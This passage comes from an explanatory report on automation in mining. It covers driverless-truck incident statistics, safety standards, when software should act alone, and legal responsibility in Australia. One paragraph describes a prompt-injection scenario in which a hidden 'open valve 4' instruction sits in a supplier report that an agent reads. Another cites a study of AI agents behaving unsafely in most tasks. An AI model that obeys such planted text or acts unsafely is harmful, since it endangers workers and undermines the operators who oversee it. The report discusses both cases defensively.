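These annual rates also conflict with the study's rates for the whole period. Pascoe and colleagues give those as 968 incidents per million hours for manual trucks, 866 for driverless trucks and 921 for both together. The combined rate of 921 is higher than the rate in any of the five years, which is impossible for an average over those years. Either the two sets of figures are based on different hours, or one contains an error. Until someone publishes the hours for each year, the 91% is weak evidence.

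The direct comparison between the two kinds of truck is more useful, and it shows a much smaller difference. Driverless trucks had an 11% lower incident rate, and even that gap could be due to chance. If incidents were independent of each other, the 95% range runs from 21% fewer incidents to 1% more.

The overall rate combines types of incident with very different results. The table gives the study's counts. Its rates are based on the hours implied by the study's totals, about 585,000 for manual trucks and 499,000 for driverless ones.

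| Type of incident | Manual trucks | Per million hours | Driverless trucks | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
| Other | 295 | 505 | 396 | 794 |
| All | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |

The injury rate was 97% lower with driverless trucks, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Most of the reduction probably came from having no one in the cab. Drivers had hurt their backs, shoulders and necks while driving over rough ground or when excavators dropped heavy loads into the truck. Remote-controlled trucks would also have prevented these injuries.

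Contacts with other machines fell by about 71%. This is better evidence about the autonomous system itself, although many of the contacts with manual trucks were excavators hitting the truck's tray. BHP also told investors that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without driverless trucks, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. Rio Tinto reported about a tenth as many collision near misses at its driverless sites as at its manual ones, as Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note. Both companies had already invested heavily in the technology, and both compared different mines, which may have had different roads and traffic.

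Driverless trucks did worse on "other" incidents, but the comparison is biased against them. These incidents included 190 cases in which a truck left its lane and 135 in which the system detected a possible collision with another machine. Software can record both automatically. When a manual truck drifts a metre out of its lane and back, there is usually no record unless the driver reports it.

### What else changed at the mine?

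Even a real fall in collisions doesn't show that software makes better driving decisions than people. Three other changes could have contributed.

The first is that fewer people worked in the pit. A mine with 40 trucks and four crews needs at least 160 drivers, plus vehicles to bring them to their trucks. Without drivers, there are fewer light-vehicle trips, fewer people climbing ladders and fewer changeovers at the trucks. Jimblebar recorded 20 manual-truck incidents linked to the ramps drivers used for changeovers. Removing the drivers removed this hazard, regardless of how well the software drove.

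The control system also kept traffic better separated by reserving stretches of road for the driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues counted 74 cases in which one manual truck failed to give way to another, and none between driverless trucks. A mine could also apply the rule that one truck must wait for another to human drivers by having the same software control a stop signal in each manned cab, though a driver might still miss or ignore the signal.

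Finally, staff paid more attention to removing objects from the trucks' path and learned to add speed limits in wet weather. Clear roads and lower speeds would help human drivers too.

A longer haul could also lower the rate without making the mine safer. Suppose a manual truck has one incident per 1,000 loads. If each trip takes 30 minutes, that is 2,000 incidents per million hours. If the pit grows and each trip takes 45 minutes, the rate drops to 1,333, although each load is as dangerous as before. Jimblebar expanded during the study, but Pascoe and colleagues do not report incidents per load.

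### Zero injuries in 90 million miles

Manufacturers usually claim that their driverless trucks have hurt nobody. According to Open Autonomy, Caterpillar reports that more than 550 of its trucks have driven 90 million miles without a lost-time injury, meaning one serious enough to keep someone off work. This is a good record, but it doesn't show that the trucks pose no risk.

The rule of three gives a rough upper limit for the risk. If an event happens at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none over a given distance is *e* raised to the power of minus the number expected. When the expected number is 3, that chance is about 5%. A company that has seen zero events can therefore divide 3 by its total distance to get the highest rate still compatible with its record at 95% confidence:

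3 ÷ 90 million miles = 1 per 30 million miles

If the count is complete and the trucks and sites have stayed similar, Caterpillar's record rules out a rate much above one lost-time injury per 30 million miles, but the true rate could be anywhere below that. To rule out a rate above one per 100 million miles, the trucks would have to cover 300 million miles without a lost-time injury.

It is also weak evidence about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. Suppose manned trucks killed one person per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that was no safer would cause 0.9 deaths on average over 90 million miles, and would have a 41% chance of the same record of no deaths. Comparing the two would require the distance driven by manned trucks, which the official death counts don't include.

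Komatsu uses a different measure, tonnes moved. When it had 579 autonomous trucks, the company claimed that they had moved more than 5.3 billion tonnes with "zero system related injuries". By the same rule, this is compatible with up to one such injury per 1.8 billion tonnes, or one in about 6 million loads of 290 tonnes. A direct comparison with Caterpillar's figure would require knowing how far each load travelled.

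The words "system related" may matter more than the number in Komatsu's claim, which does not define them. At Jimblebar, all three injuries involving driverless trucks happened to people who were refuelling, testing or repairing them. One person was hurt lifting a fuel hose, another when a braking device engaged suddenly, and the third by putting a hand into a rotating lidar unit that looked stationary. A company might reasonably exclude the fuel hose injury as unrelated to the system, but excluding the other two would be harder to justify.

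Distance is a poor measure of the risk to people who approach a stopped truck. If a network failure stops 20 trucks for two hours and a worker walks up to each one, the trucks add no miles, but 20 people risk having a truck drive off as they try to board, as two did in Western Australia. A fleet with a bad network could look fairly safe per mile because its trucks travel long distances without injuries between stops.

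It would be better to count these injuries per approach. If 550 trucks each needed one visit a day, workers would approach them about 200,000 times a year. A year without an injury would then be compatible with a risk as high as one injury in about 67,000 approaches. Counting per mile would still be useful for collisions on the road, and counting per hour for comparing the total risk to everyone in the pit.

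### The comparison nobody has made

The comparison at Jimblebar was between manned trucks and driverless ones. It did not include manned trucks with the best available warnings or with automatic braking, so nobody can tell from it how much of the benefit came from letting software act and how much came from better sensors, clearer roads or having nobody in the cab.

The simplest trial would use trucks of one type, all with the same sensors. Half the trucks would only warn the driver, and the other half would warn and then brake. In the first group, the software would also record when it would have braked, so researchers could see whether the driver responded in time. They would count collisions, near misses and needless stops per hour, and check a sample of recordings for people the sensors missed.

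Mines have already had opportunities to collect some of this information. When MSHA prepared its rule, commenters suggested a "cold-start period" in which the system would give warnings but not stop the machine, so that miners could get used to it. Such a period could have shown how often a warning alone was enough. MSHA did not allow it underground after the compliance date, because the machine had to be able to stop by then. Withholding a safeguard that the law requires would be hard to justify, but a mine could run a warning-only trial while fitting the equipment to its trucks in stages.

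Such a trial would be large, but a big mining company could run it across several sites. If trucks that only warned had 100 near misses per million hours and automatic braking halved that rate, the trial would need about 490,000 hours per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is around 80 trucks per group for a year, at 6,000 hours per truck. A trial that counted only deaths would need far more trucks or many more years.

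A similar trial for dispatch or plant settings would compare advice with direct control, using the same model for both. Mines currently have little evidence on whether metallurgists catch dangerous recommendations more often than they reject good ones.

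## Which decisions should software take, and how are its limits enforced?

Mines have to decide what their software may do alone, although no one has yet run a trial comparing advice with direct control. Some people in the industry want software to act wherever it can, and others want it only to recommend. A middle position lets it take only those reversible actions that the mine has authorised in advance.

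### Three positions

The main reason for letting software act is that advice has no value until somebody acts on it. In International Mining's *Agentic AI in mining* (2026), Fatimah Abdulghafur, co-founder of the AI-agent company Tolun AI, argues that most AI in mining stops at a recommendation and leaves a person to do the work. Software can also respond as quickly at night as during the day. Turner Caldwell takes the most ambitious version of this position, planning to bring human involvement in routine decisions at Copper One "to near zero".

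Few mining companies let AI agents act on their own. Abdulghafur, who has an interest in selling such agents, found only one published case of AI acting unattended at a mining company. At a port run by the Brazilian company Vale, software predicts dust and turns on three mist cannons. Her count may be too low, because Hindustan Zinc describes its chemical dosing as autonomous. Mist cannons are a sensible place to start, since a wrong forecast wastes some water and does little other harm.

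Microsoft director Akilan Kapilan wants models only to recommend and specialists to set the limits, the Canadian Mining Journal reports from the Mining Forum in September 2026. A model's wrong answer then can't affect the plant unless a person acts on it. This works less well when the person relies on the same faulty data as the software, as with the closed road.

Guerin and colleagues take the middle position with EI2ROC's automatic setting. They argue that an error is worse when nobody can undo it. Abdulghafur ends up close to this position. She would give an agent more freedom based on its track record, but would still require approval for anything a person can't easily undo.

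### Applying four tests

Four questions help to choose between these positions. Can the mine undo the action? How much time is there? How bad could the result be? Would a person know something the software doesn't? The table applies these questions to six decisions.

| Decision | Can the mine undo it? | Time available | Worst likely harm | Would a person know more? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
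| Braking for an obstacle | No | About a second | Death | Seldom | Software acts |
| Assigning a truck on open roads | Usually | Seconds to minutes | Lost production | Sometimes | Software acts |
| Changing a chemical dose | Partly | Minutes to hours | Lost metal | Sometimes | Software acts within a narrow range |
| Restarting a truck that people may be near | No | Minutes | Death | Yes, if they can see the truck | A person approves |
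| Reopening a closed road | Not once a truck is on it | Minutes to hours | Death | Yes, after an inspection | A person decides |
| Changing the mine plan | Seldom | Weeks | Very large losses | Yes | Software recommends |

No single position suits all six. A mine that only allowed recommendations would have no automatic braking, and one that automated everything would let a truck restart beside a worker. The middle position, a strict ban on irreversible actions by software, would need an exception for automatic braking, because a mine can't undo a hard stop on a wet road.

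A practical exception is to let software take protective action without approval but require a person to relax a restriction. For example, the software could close a road or slow the trucks on it, but only a person could reopen the road. Engineers would still have to check that each protective action is safe, because sudden stops have caused trucks to leave their lanes and can be dangerous in a processing plant.

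Even a reversible action becomes costly if it is wrong and nobody notices. A controller can restore the old chemical dose in a minute, but that doesn't recover the copper already lost with the waste. In the earlier dosing example, one percentage point of recovery was worth $520 an hour, so a mistake that lowered recovery by one point for a 12-hour shift would cost $6,240. The list of permitted actions should therefore specify how long each action may run before someone checks the result.

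### When is approval worth its cost?

For decisions that put only production at risk, a mine can compare the cost of asking for approval with the losses it prevents. Approval pays if:

*p* × *h* × *L* > *D* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

- *p* is the chance that the software's action is wrong.
- *h* is the chance that the person catches a wrong action.
- *L* is the loss the mine avoids when the person catches it.
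- *D* is the cost of the delay, which applies to every action.
- *f* is the chance that the person refuses a good action.
- *G* is the gain the mine then loses.

Suppose 1% of actions are wrong and the person approving them catches 30% of those. Waiting for approval costs $20 per action. The person also refuses 5% of good actions, and each of these refusals loses $1,000. Approval then costs 20 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 1,000 = $69.50 per action, of which $49.50 comes from refusing good actions.

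| Loss avoided (*L*) | Benefit of approval | Cost of approval | Result per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.01 × 0.3 × 50,000 = $150 | $69.50 | Approval gains $80.50 |
| $5,000 | 0.01 × 0.3 × 5,000 = $15 | $69.50 | Approval loses $54.50 |

The two sides are equal at a loss of about $23,000, so the mine could let the software make small changes alone and have it ask a person about any change that could lose the mine more than that.

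The result depends heavily on how well people check. If a tired operator catches only 10% of wrong actions, the benefit in the $50,000 case falls to $50, which is less than the approval costs. Approval pays only if the operator catches at least 14%. Few mines are likely to know what share their operators catch, but they could estimate it by planting wrong actions in a simulator.

The error rate is also uncertain. If reviewers find 10 wrong actions among 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the $50,000 case, requiring approval saves money if the error rate is above about 0.47%, so even 1,000 reviewed actions would barely be enough to show that it does. It may be cheaper to prevent the errors, for example by updating the road map faster.

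### Why risk to life needs firm limits

The same calculation can give an unacceptable answer when lives are at stake. Suppose one truck assignment in a million would kill someone, and a mine values preventing a death at $10 million. If approval has a 30% chance of catching the error, it is worth $3 per assignment but costs about $70, so under this rule the mine would not require it. But a fleet making 400 assignments an hour makes 3.5 million a year, so the mine would expect about 3.5 deaths a year without approval and about 2.5 with it.

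Neither option is acceptable, so the mine needs a limit that rules out the dangerous action, such as a ban on sending a truck onto any road where someone is on foot. With such a limit, the mine also doesn't have to estimate a one-in-a-million probability, which it could rarely do with any confidence.

The calculation also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The company gets the extra ore, while a mechanic or a water cart driver may face the danger. NSW Resources warns that autonomous equipment reduces risks to some workers but exposes others to additional and different ones. The total risk could fall even as the risk to people who recover stopped trucks rises.

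*System Safety for Autonomous Mining* (2021), a white paper from the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry network, counts a system as safe when its risks are acceptable, for instance "as low as reasonably practicable". Engineers can therefore consider cost when deciding whether to add a second radar or widen an exclusion zone. Once they have set a limit, the dispatch software should have no way to relax it to move more tonnes.

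### Finding the hazards first

A limit protects only against a danger that someone has foreseen. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four methods for finding such dangers where people work with automated or remotely controlled equipment. According to the project page of Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the University of Queensland led the study, and a coal company paid for it under an undertaking to the New South Wales regulator.

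The methods start from different questions, which a stopped driverless truck can illustrate.

- HAZID, a preliminary hazard analysis, asks a group to list unwanted events, their causes and the controls. Someone may recall a truck that moved while a worker was boarding.
- FMECA (failure mode and effects criticality analysis) asks how each part could fail. The group may list a failed radio mast, then wrongly treat the stopped truck as the end of the danger.
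- STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts with a diagram of who or what controls each action. It then asks what would happen if a command were missing, wrong, too early or too late. A "go" command that arrives too early could move the truck while someone is on the ladder.
- SAfER (strategies analysis for enhancing resilience) asks how people might really do the job. A worker may copy a colleague who boards without suspending the truck.

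Hassall and colleagues held three one-day workshops in 2021, on driverless surface haulage, an automated longwall and a remotely operated coal-processing plant. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each workshop. Participants spent about 75 minutes on each method, including the introduction, then scored the methods from 1 to 5.

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
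| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

SAfER scored highest for effectiveness, but the highest and lowest scores differed by only 0.26 points. The team didn't collect the follow-up survey from the haulage workshop, so the scores come from at most 17 industry participants. Participants agreed less about SAfER than about the other methods, and no workshop completed a full SAfER analysis. Every workshop covered the methods in the same order, with STPA last, when participants were probably tired.

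The scores also measure opinions, not how many real hazards each method found. Hassall and colleagues observed that the methods identified similar information and concluded that no single method was enough. They suggest starting with an STPA-style diagram, then using HAZID for an existing system or an STPA-guided FMECA for a new one, and adding part of SAfER to cover people's decisions. Using HAZID only for existing systems is reasonable, because participants said it depends on people who know a system's history, and a new system has none. But nobody has tested whether the combination finds more hazards.

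### Independent protection

A limit inside the program that chooses the action is weak protection, because a single fault can affect both the limit and the choice. An independent protective layer has its own sensor, its own controller and its own way to stop the machine. In a plant, a float switch could shut off the dosing pump when a tank is nearly full, even if the main software commands more dosing.

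If each of two layers fails once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 demands, and this accounts for a tenth of each layer's failures, both fail together about once in 900, or about 11 times as often. Engineers therefore have to look for shared parts, including networks and maps, before they treat two layers as independent.

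Functional safety means engineering protective functions to work with a stated reliability. If a dangerous situation arises once a year and the mine will tolerate a failed automatic stop only once in 500 years, the stop may fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed. That falls within SIL 2, the grade discussed earlier. Engineers must show that the hardware is reliable enough and that they have specified, written and tested the software with the care that grade requires.

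Removing the driver makes this work more important. Gareth Topham, a functional-safety specialist at Rio Tinto, told International Mining that people in mines deal with unexpected situations every day. A technical system that replaces those people must therefore be shown to reduce the risk as far as reasonably possible.

### What ISO 17757 requires

The international standard ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, along with the systems that support them. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition, requires a documented risk assessment and safety controls that meet the appropriate functional-safety level. It also has specific rules for stopping and approaching machines:

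- Each machine must have its own means of stopping on board, and people must also be able to stop it from a safe distance.
- If the system has a remote supervisor station, the operator there must be able to stop every machine under his or her control.
- If the risk assessment shows a need, people in the field must have a separate remote stop.
- After either kind of stop, an operator must act before the machine can move again.
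- The machine must show its operating mode and have an "approach mode", in which it cannot move unless someone on board intervenes.

The second edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), is still current after a review in 2024. It keeps the first edition's headings for stopping, braking and access, and adds a section on assessing conformity.

Suppliers should also document the longest delay before the brakes engage. A mine could use this figure to decide how far people must stay from a moving truck.

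The standard distinguishes a "halted state", in which all motion has stopped and an operator must act to restart the machine, from a "safe state", in which the risk is acceptable whether or not the machine is running. A truck waiting for a clear road is not halted. The first edition's restart rule covers machines stopped by the operator's all-stop or the remote stop. It might not have covered the trucks that restarted as people went to board them, because the software had stopped those trucks.

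In a safer restart, someone near the truck would first confirm that everyone is clear. The controller would then send the command, and the truck would sound its horn and wait before moving. During maintenance, even a halted truck may hold dangerous energy, for example in a raised bed or pressurised hydraulic fluid. The NSW Resources Regulator's critical controls for autonomous equipment therefore include isolating machines, releasing their stored energy and verifying that both steps have been done.

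ISO also describes access control for the area where machines run autonomously. A gate or an electronic system can track and authorise everyone who enters or leaves. Safe to Work's *GMG releases functional safety guidelines for autonomous mining* reports that mines need emergency procedures for the same area, covering how to stop the machines, approach them, remove one that has broken down, and train rescuers.

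These rules don't cover all mining software. ISO 17757 is about mobile machines and doesn't set safety requirements for a flotation plant or for an AI agent that answers a dispatcher's questions. WorkSafe WA's code of practice (2025) is also about mobile machines, and excludes those on rails, such as driverless trains. Plant engineers can still use general functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508.

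### Why are learned models hard to verify?

Functional-safety standards work best when engineers can write down what the software must do and check that it does. For a rule such as "stop the pump above 90%", a tester can try 89%, 90% and 91% and read the code. Software that recognises people can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every way a person might look in dust, rain and darkness, or point to the line of code that recognises one.

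The Global Mining Guidelines Group's white paper discusses this under "non-deterministic" software, which it defines to include complex sensor processing as well as machine learning. The label is slightly misleading, because a trained model with fixed values can give the same output for the same input every time. However, its output is hard to predict for an input nobody has tried.

Showing that a model is reliable by testing alone takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The tests also have to resemble the conditions the model will meet, so 3,000 pictures of people on dry roads are little evidence of how it will perform in snow. Retraining can change the model's behaviour on any input, so engineers may have to repeat the tests.

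The white paper concludes that engineers probably cannot credit such software with much risk reduction, so they need other controls, such as independent fixed-rule software or a mechanical barrier. The group's later *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) considers existing functional-safety standards unsuited to obstacle detection, but excludes machine learning from its scope. Mines therefore have clear advice to add other controls around a learned model, but much less on how to judge the model itself.

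Independent protection can also undo some of the benefit of learned software. A separate lidar with a fixed threshold would be easier to verify, but trucks might again stop for dust, a problem Caterpillar says its learned software ended. Radar penetrates dust better, so it may be a more useful second layer. Otherwise, the mine could accept slower trucks in heavy dust.

### Protecting commands and positions

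An operating limit gives no protection against an attacker who can change it. A truck's software should check who sent each command, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it is recent. Without the last check, someone could record a genuine "go" command in the morning and replay it in the afternoon, when a mechanic is under the truck. Changing a speed limit or reopening a road should also require more authority than pressing an emergency stop.

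False satellite signals are another danger. A sudden jump of ten metres in the reported position is easy to detect, because the truck's wheels and motion sensors show that it didn't move that far. A false signal that drifts by one centimetre a second may escape this check and would put the truck two metres off its line in 200 seconds. The truck needs another reference, such as the measured distance to a bank at the edge of the road, and should stop if the readings differ too much.

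AI agents bring a different problem because they may treat text in a file as an instruction. Someone could hide "open valve 4" in a supplier's report that an agent reads during a maintenance check. Abdulghafur says that nobody has solved this problem, and recommends limiting what an agent can do if it follows a hidden instruction. Each agent would have a list of permitted tools, and the system would block it from using any others. For example, an agent that only writes maintenance reports does not need access to the valves.

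Guerin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI agents behaved unsafely in 51–73% of tasks that gave them the chance, depending on the model. These weren't mining tasks, and newer models may do better, but the rates are far too high for the agent's own judgment to be the only safeguard.

### From silent running to bounded control

A mine can release the software in stages, with tests between them, so it doesn't have to choose the final level of autonomy on the first day. The table shows how this might work for chemical dosing.

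| Stage | What the software does | Test before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records the dose it would choose, without showing anyone | Specialists judge its choices at least as good as the staff's, for every type of ore |
| Advice | Shows the dose to a metallurgist, who decides | Recovery or cost improves over similar periods without the advice |
| Approval | Sends the dose after a person agrees | Few refusals prove justified, and staff catch planted errors |
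| Bounded control | Changes the dose alone, in small steps within a narrow range | The mine widens the range only after new tests |

In silent running, staff don't see the software's choices, so their own decisions provide a fair comparison. Reviewers should check cases where the software and staff agreed as well as those where they differed, because both may have relied on the same faulty sensor. Silent running can't show what would have happened at a dose nobody used, so the mine still needs a cautious trial with real changes.

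The mine should set the pass mark before each test, because a team disappointed by the results may be tempted to lower it. Tolun AI set 36 measures in advance for its exploration studies and reports that it met 11, missed 18 and has not yet settled seven. That is a poor score, but publishing it gives customers more reason for trust than publishing only the successes would.

Guerin and colleagues also want software to meet a higher standard the more autonomy it has. Software that only makes suggestions needs to do better than a dispatcher working without it. In the automatic setting it needs to be nearly perfect, though they give no exact success rate. At every level, they require a complete record of decisions and no harmful actions in safety-critical tests.

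A good track record is much easier to build for common decisions than for rare ones. Software that chooses a dose every ten minutes makes about 3,000 choices in three weeks, although they may all concern similar ore. If a mine restarts two stopped trucks a day, it takes more than four years to reach 3,000 restarts. A person may therefore have to keep approving restarts, however well the software has done so far.

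Withdrawing automatic control should be quicker than granting it. The mine could withdraw it when a key sensor fails, the ore falls outside the tested range, or the software issues a command that would exceed a limit. A separate monitor should trigger the withdrawal, since faulty software may not detect its own fault. The plant could first return to a fixed, well-tested dose, because handing control straight to an operator who hasn't set a dose by hand for months would add another risk.

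Software updates can invalidate earlier tests. The Global Mining Guidelines Group's 2023 guideline recommends analysing the effect of an upgrade, testing it, planning its installation and monitoring the results. For a learned model, the mine should also repeat the old tests and run the new version alongside the old one without letting it control equipment. If the new version chooses a different dose in 2% of cases, for example, specialists can examine those cases before it controls a pump. The mine should keep the old version ready to restore, and an agent's supplier should not be able to replace the underlying language model without the mine's agreement.

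## Who answers for a decision that nobody approved?

Limits and staged tests make bad decisions rarer, but some will still reach the equipment. If a driverless truck hits someone, the question of who is responsible may be legal, managerial or moral. Legal liability means a court or regulator can punish someone or order them to pay compensation. Managerial accountability means someone has to explain the decision to the company and fix the problem, and may lose a bonus or a job over it. Moral responsibility means someone deserves blame, which usually requires that they could have known what might happen and had a real chance to prevent it.

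Liability, blame and the duty to account for a mistake often fall on different parties. A company can be liable for a collision for which no individual deserves much blame, and a new manager may have to account for a predecessor's mistake.

### What changes when nobody signs off?

Suppose a truck follows an assignment to shovel B down the closed road and injures a worker clearing the slump. The record contains a name if a dispatcher approved the assignment, but not if the software acted alone.

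When software acts without a person's approval, legal liability changes least, because safety law generally puts the main duty on the business either way. The biggest change is to managerial accountability. If a dispatcher approved the decision, a manager can ask the dispatcher why. If nobody did, the manager has to ask the people who keep the map up to date, who set the operating limits, and who decided that the software was ready, which is possible only if the mine gave those jobs to named people.

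When software chooses the road, moral responsibility is spread among more people. The dispatcher didn't make the choice, but someone may have known that closures took half an hour to reach the map and let the trucks run anyway. That decision affected every truck, so whoever made it may deserve more blame than a dispatcher who approved one bad route among hundreds.

### Blame without control

Software that only recommends decisions can leave an operator with the blame and very little choice. The dispatcher in the earlier example, who has 9 seconds to approve each assignment, can't check the roads but is still on record as agreeing. Refusing is also risky, because a dispatcher who overrules good advice lowers the mine's production.

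*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although a lamp in the control room had misled them. The lamp showed that the control system had sent a signal to close a valve, not that the valve had closed.

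A later case supports the idea but also shows its limits. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road while the safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had done something wrong, so this wasn't pure scapegoating, but the person with the least power over the system was the only one convicted.

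A mine can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what it will hold operators accountable for. At Bagdad, the general manager promised not to blame staff for extra costs or breakdowns, which moved accountability for the faster feed from the operators to him.

### Can responsibility disappear altogether?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. We usually hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. The maker answers for a faulty brake, and the driver answers for misusing a good one. But some software keeps learning while people use it, and can change the rules it follows. Its maker and user may then be unable to predict or control what it does, so blaming either would be unfair, even though someone has been harmed. Matthias concludes that society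 must either give up such machines or accept a gap that ordinary ideas of responsibility can't fill.

The usual reply is that people chose, configured and supervised the software, so they should answer for those choices. Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human decisions about how to design and use the technology, not on its complexity alone. People can be at fault for an error even if they didn't predict it. For example, an engineer who releases an unpredictable model without an independent way to stop the truck has taken a foreseeable risk.

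For mining, the reply is more convincing than the original argument. Much of the equipment follows fixed rules, and a mine can stop a learned model from changing after training. But the reply doesn't remove the problem completely. If a supplier tested its software well, the mine set sensible limits, and a rare combination of dust and light still hid a person from the sensors, perhaps nobody deserves much blame. The law can still make a company pay, because liability doesn't always require blame.

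### Duties under Australian law

Every Australian state except Victoria bases its general work health and safety law on a shared model, although Queensland has separate Acts for its mines. In Western Australia, the Work Health and Safety Act 2020 has applied to mines since March 2022 and places duties on everyone with some control over the equipment.

| Who | Main duty | Example with driverless trucks |
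|---|---|---|
| Mine operator | Keep workers safe, so far as reasonably practicable | Make sure the map matches the ground |
| Company officers | Use due diligence: understand the hazards, provide resources, and check that staff use them | Ask how often staff open a road before marking it |
| Designers, makers and suppliers | Make the equipment safe, so far as reasonably practicable, test it, and pass on safety information | Tell the mine the longest delay before the brakes engage |
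| Workers | Take reasonable care of themselves and others, and follow reasonable instructions | Keep out of an active truck lane |

What is "reasonably practicable" depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what people know or ought to know about it, and what could prevent it. Cost is considered after these factors, and can excuse a company only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

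Several people can hold the same duty at once, each to the extent that they can influence the matter, and none of them can transfer it to someone else. A mine therefore can't escape its duty by signing a contract that makes the truck supplier responsible for safety. Similarly, the law firm Holding Redlich says that a business remains responsible for a safety risk even if an "upstream" algorithm allocated the work.

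The mine operator must also set up a safety management system before mining starts, according to Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022). Western Australia adds a duty for people who provide safety services, who could include a consultant assessing a driverless-truck project. The Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee's *Communique 17 June 2026* (2026) records that submissions to a review of the Act raised concerns about unintended consequences of this duty.

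The most serious offence, industrial manslaughter, carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual. It requires that the person knew their conduct was likely to cause death or serious harm and disregarded that. This is hard to prove if a map error that nobody noticed causes a death, but easier if a manager had read several reports of the same error and done nothing.

Regulators can hold a mine responsible even when no part has failed. Jacques le Roux, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, told Mining Monthly that the equipment in the Goonyella collision had no defects. He said mine operators are responsible for working with manufacturers on controls such as proximity detection, and that the regulator then audits their systems. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union went further, saying Queensland's coal-mine safety law needed updating and that people who operate machines remotely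 need clear rules for starting them.

### Western Australia's 2015 code

Western Australia released its code of practice on autonomous mining in September 2015, after 18 months' work, according to Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining*. The Department of Mines and Petroleum divided responsibilities between "system builders", who design, supply or install the equipment, and "system operators", who use it. Builders should give the mine performance specifications and explain any remaining risk. Operators should train staff, manage changes, and investigate incidents together with the builder. A mine that builds its own system has both sets of responsibilities.

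A court can use a code of practice as evidence of what people knew about a hazard and what was reasonably practicable. The code is not itself a law, so a company can meet its legal duties in another way if that way is at least as safe.

The code lists "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" among the risks to consider, which is almost exactly what happened at Jimblebar. *Public comment sought on safety of autonomous mining in WA* gives Friday 22 August as the deadline for comments on the draft. That date fits 2014 and would be six days after the collision. The timing doesn't prove that the collision led to the warning, but after 2015 no mine could easily claim that an unmarked junction was an unforeseeable danger.

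The code does not cover underground coal mines or remote operations centres, although controllers in those centres may direct the trucks.

Western Australia has been revising the code for several years. Martin Ralph, then the state's chief inspector of mines, told Mining Monthly that a review would bring it into line with the new safety law and changes in technology. The state has apparently not published a revised version. WorkSafe WA updated the code's web page in 2025, but the text is still the 2015 version and refers to the 1994 mine safety Act. The federal government's business website still lists the code in its ABLIS entry, *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*.

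The state also has a newer code on mine traffic, WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (August 2026). It covers traffic plans, road design and mobile equipment, but its summary doesn't mention autonomous trucks. Before endorsing it, the Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee replaced "haul roads" with "road" in the scope so that the code would cover every mine road. It would therefore probably cover an unmarked turning loop. The state approved this code under the 2020 Act, according to Inside State Government's *New Code of Practice released for WA mining sector safety*, so it has stronger legal standing than the code on autonomous mining.

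At the same meeting in June, committee members complained about the long process and extensive approvals required for guidance. The state has funded three extra mining guidance officers, which may help. The committee's summary mentions draft codes but gives no date for the one on autonomous mining.

### New South Wales and digital work systems

New South Wales has passed a law that covers both software that recommends decisions and software that takes them, but its main duties do not yet appear to be in force. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which would include both a one-line dispatch rule and a neural network.

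A business will have to ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that such systems don't put workers at risk. It will have a separate duty when a system allocates work, and Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* lists what it must consider, including excessive workloads and excessive monitoring. At a driverless-truck mine, this could protect the controllers as well as people in the pit. If software assigns one controller all of a fleet's stopped trucks, the workload could be unreasonable even if every truck is driving safely.

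Union officials with an entry permit could also require a company to help them inspect a system connected with a suspected breach, after at least 48 hours' notice. A company that refuses could be fined up to $66,770. Business groups object that unions might see private emails and staff records.

The New South Wales changes became law on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for writing guidelines on union inspections took effect. Holding Redlich wrote that the main duties could start without the guidelines, but SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* puts the start at least a month after the guidelines come out. The regulator's account is the safer one to follow, and it plans three rounds of consultation first. No start date seems to have been announced publicly, and Mallesons reports that the state's opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins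 the next election.

Many lawyers think the existing duty already covered such software. If they are right, a mine in New South Wales must already manage these risks, and the new law mainly makes this harder to deny. Since 1 July 2026, a business in the state must also follow an approved code of practice or show that its own method is at least as safe, according to Mondaq's *WHS Reform And Psychosocial Risk*.

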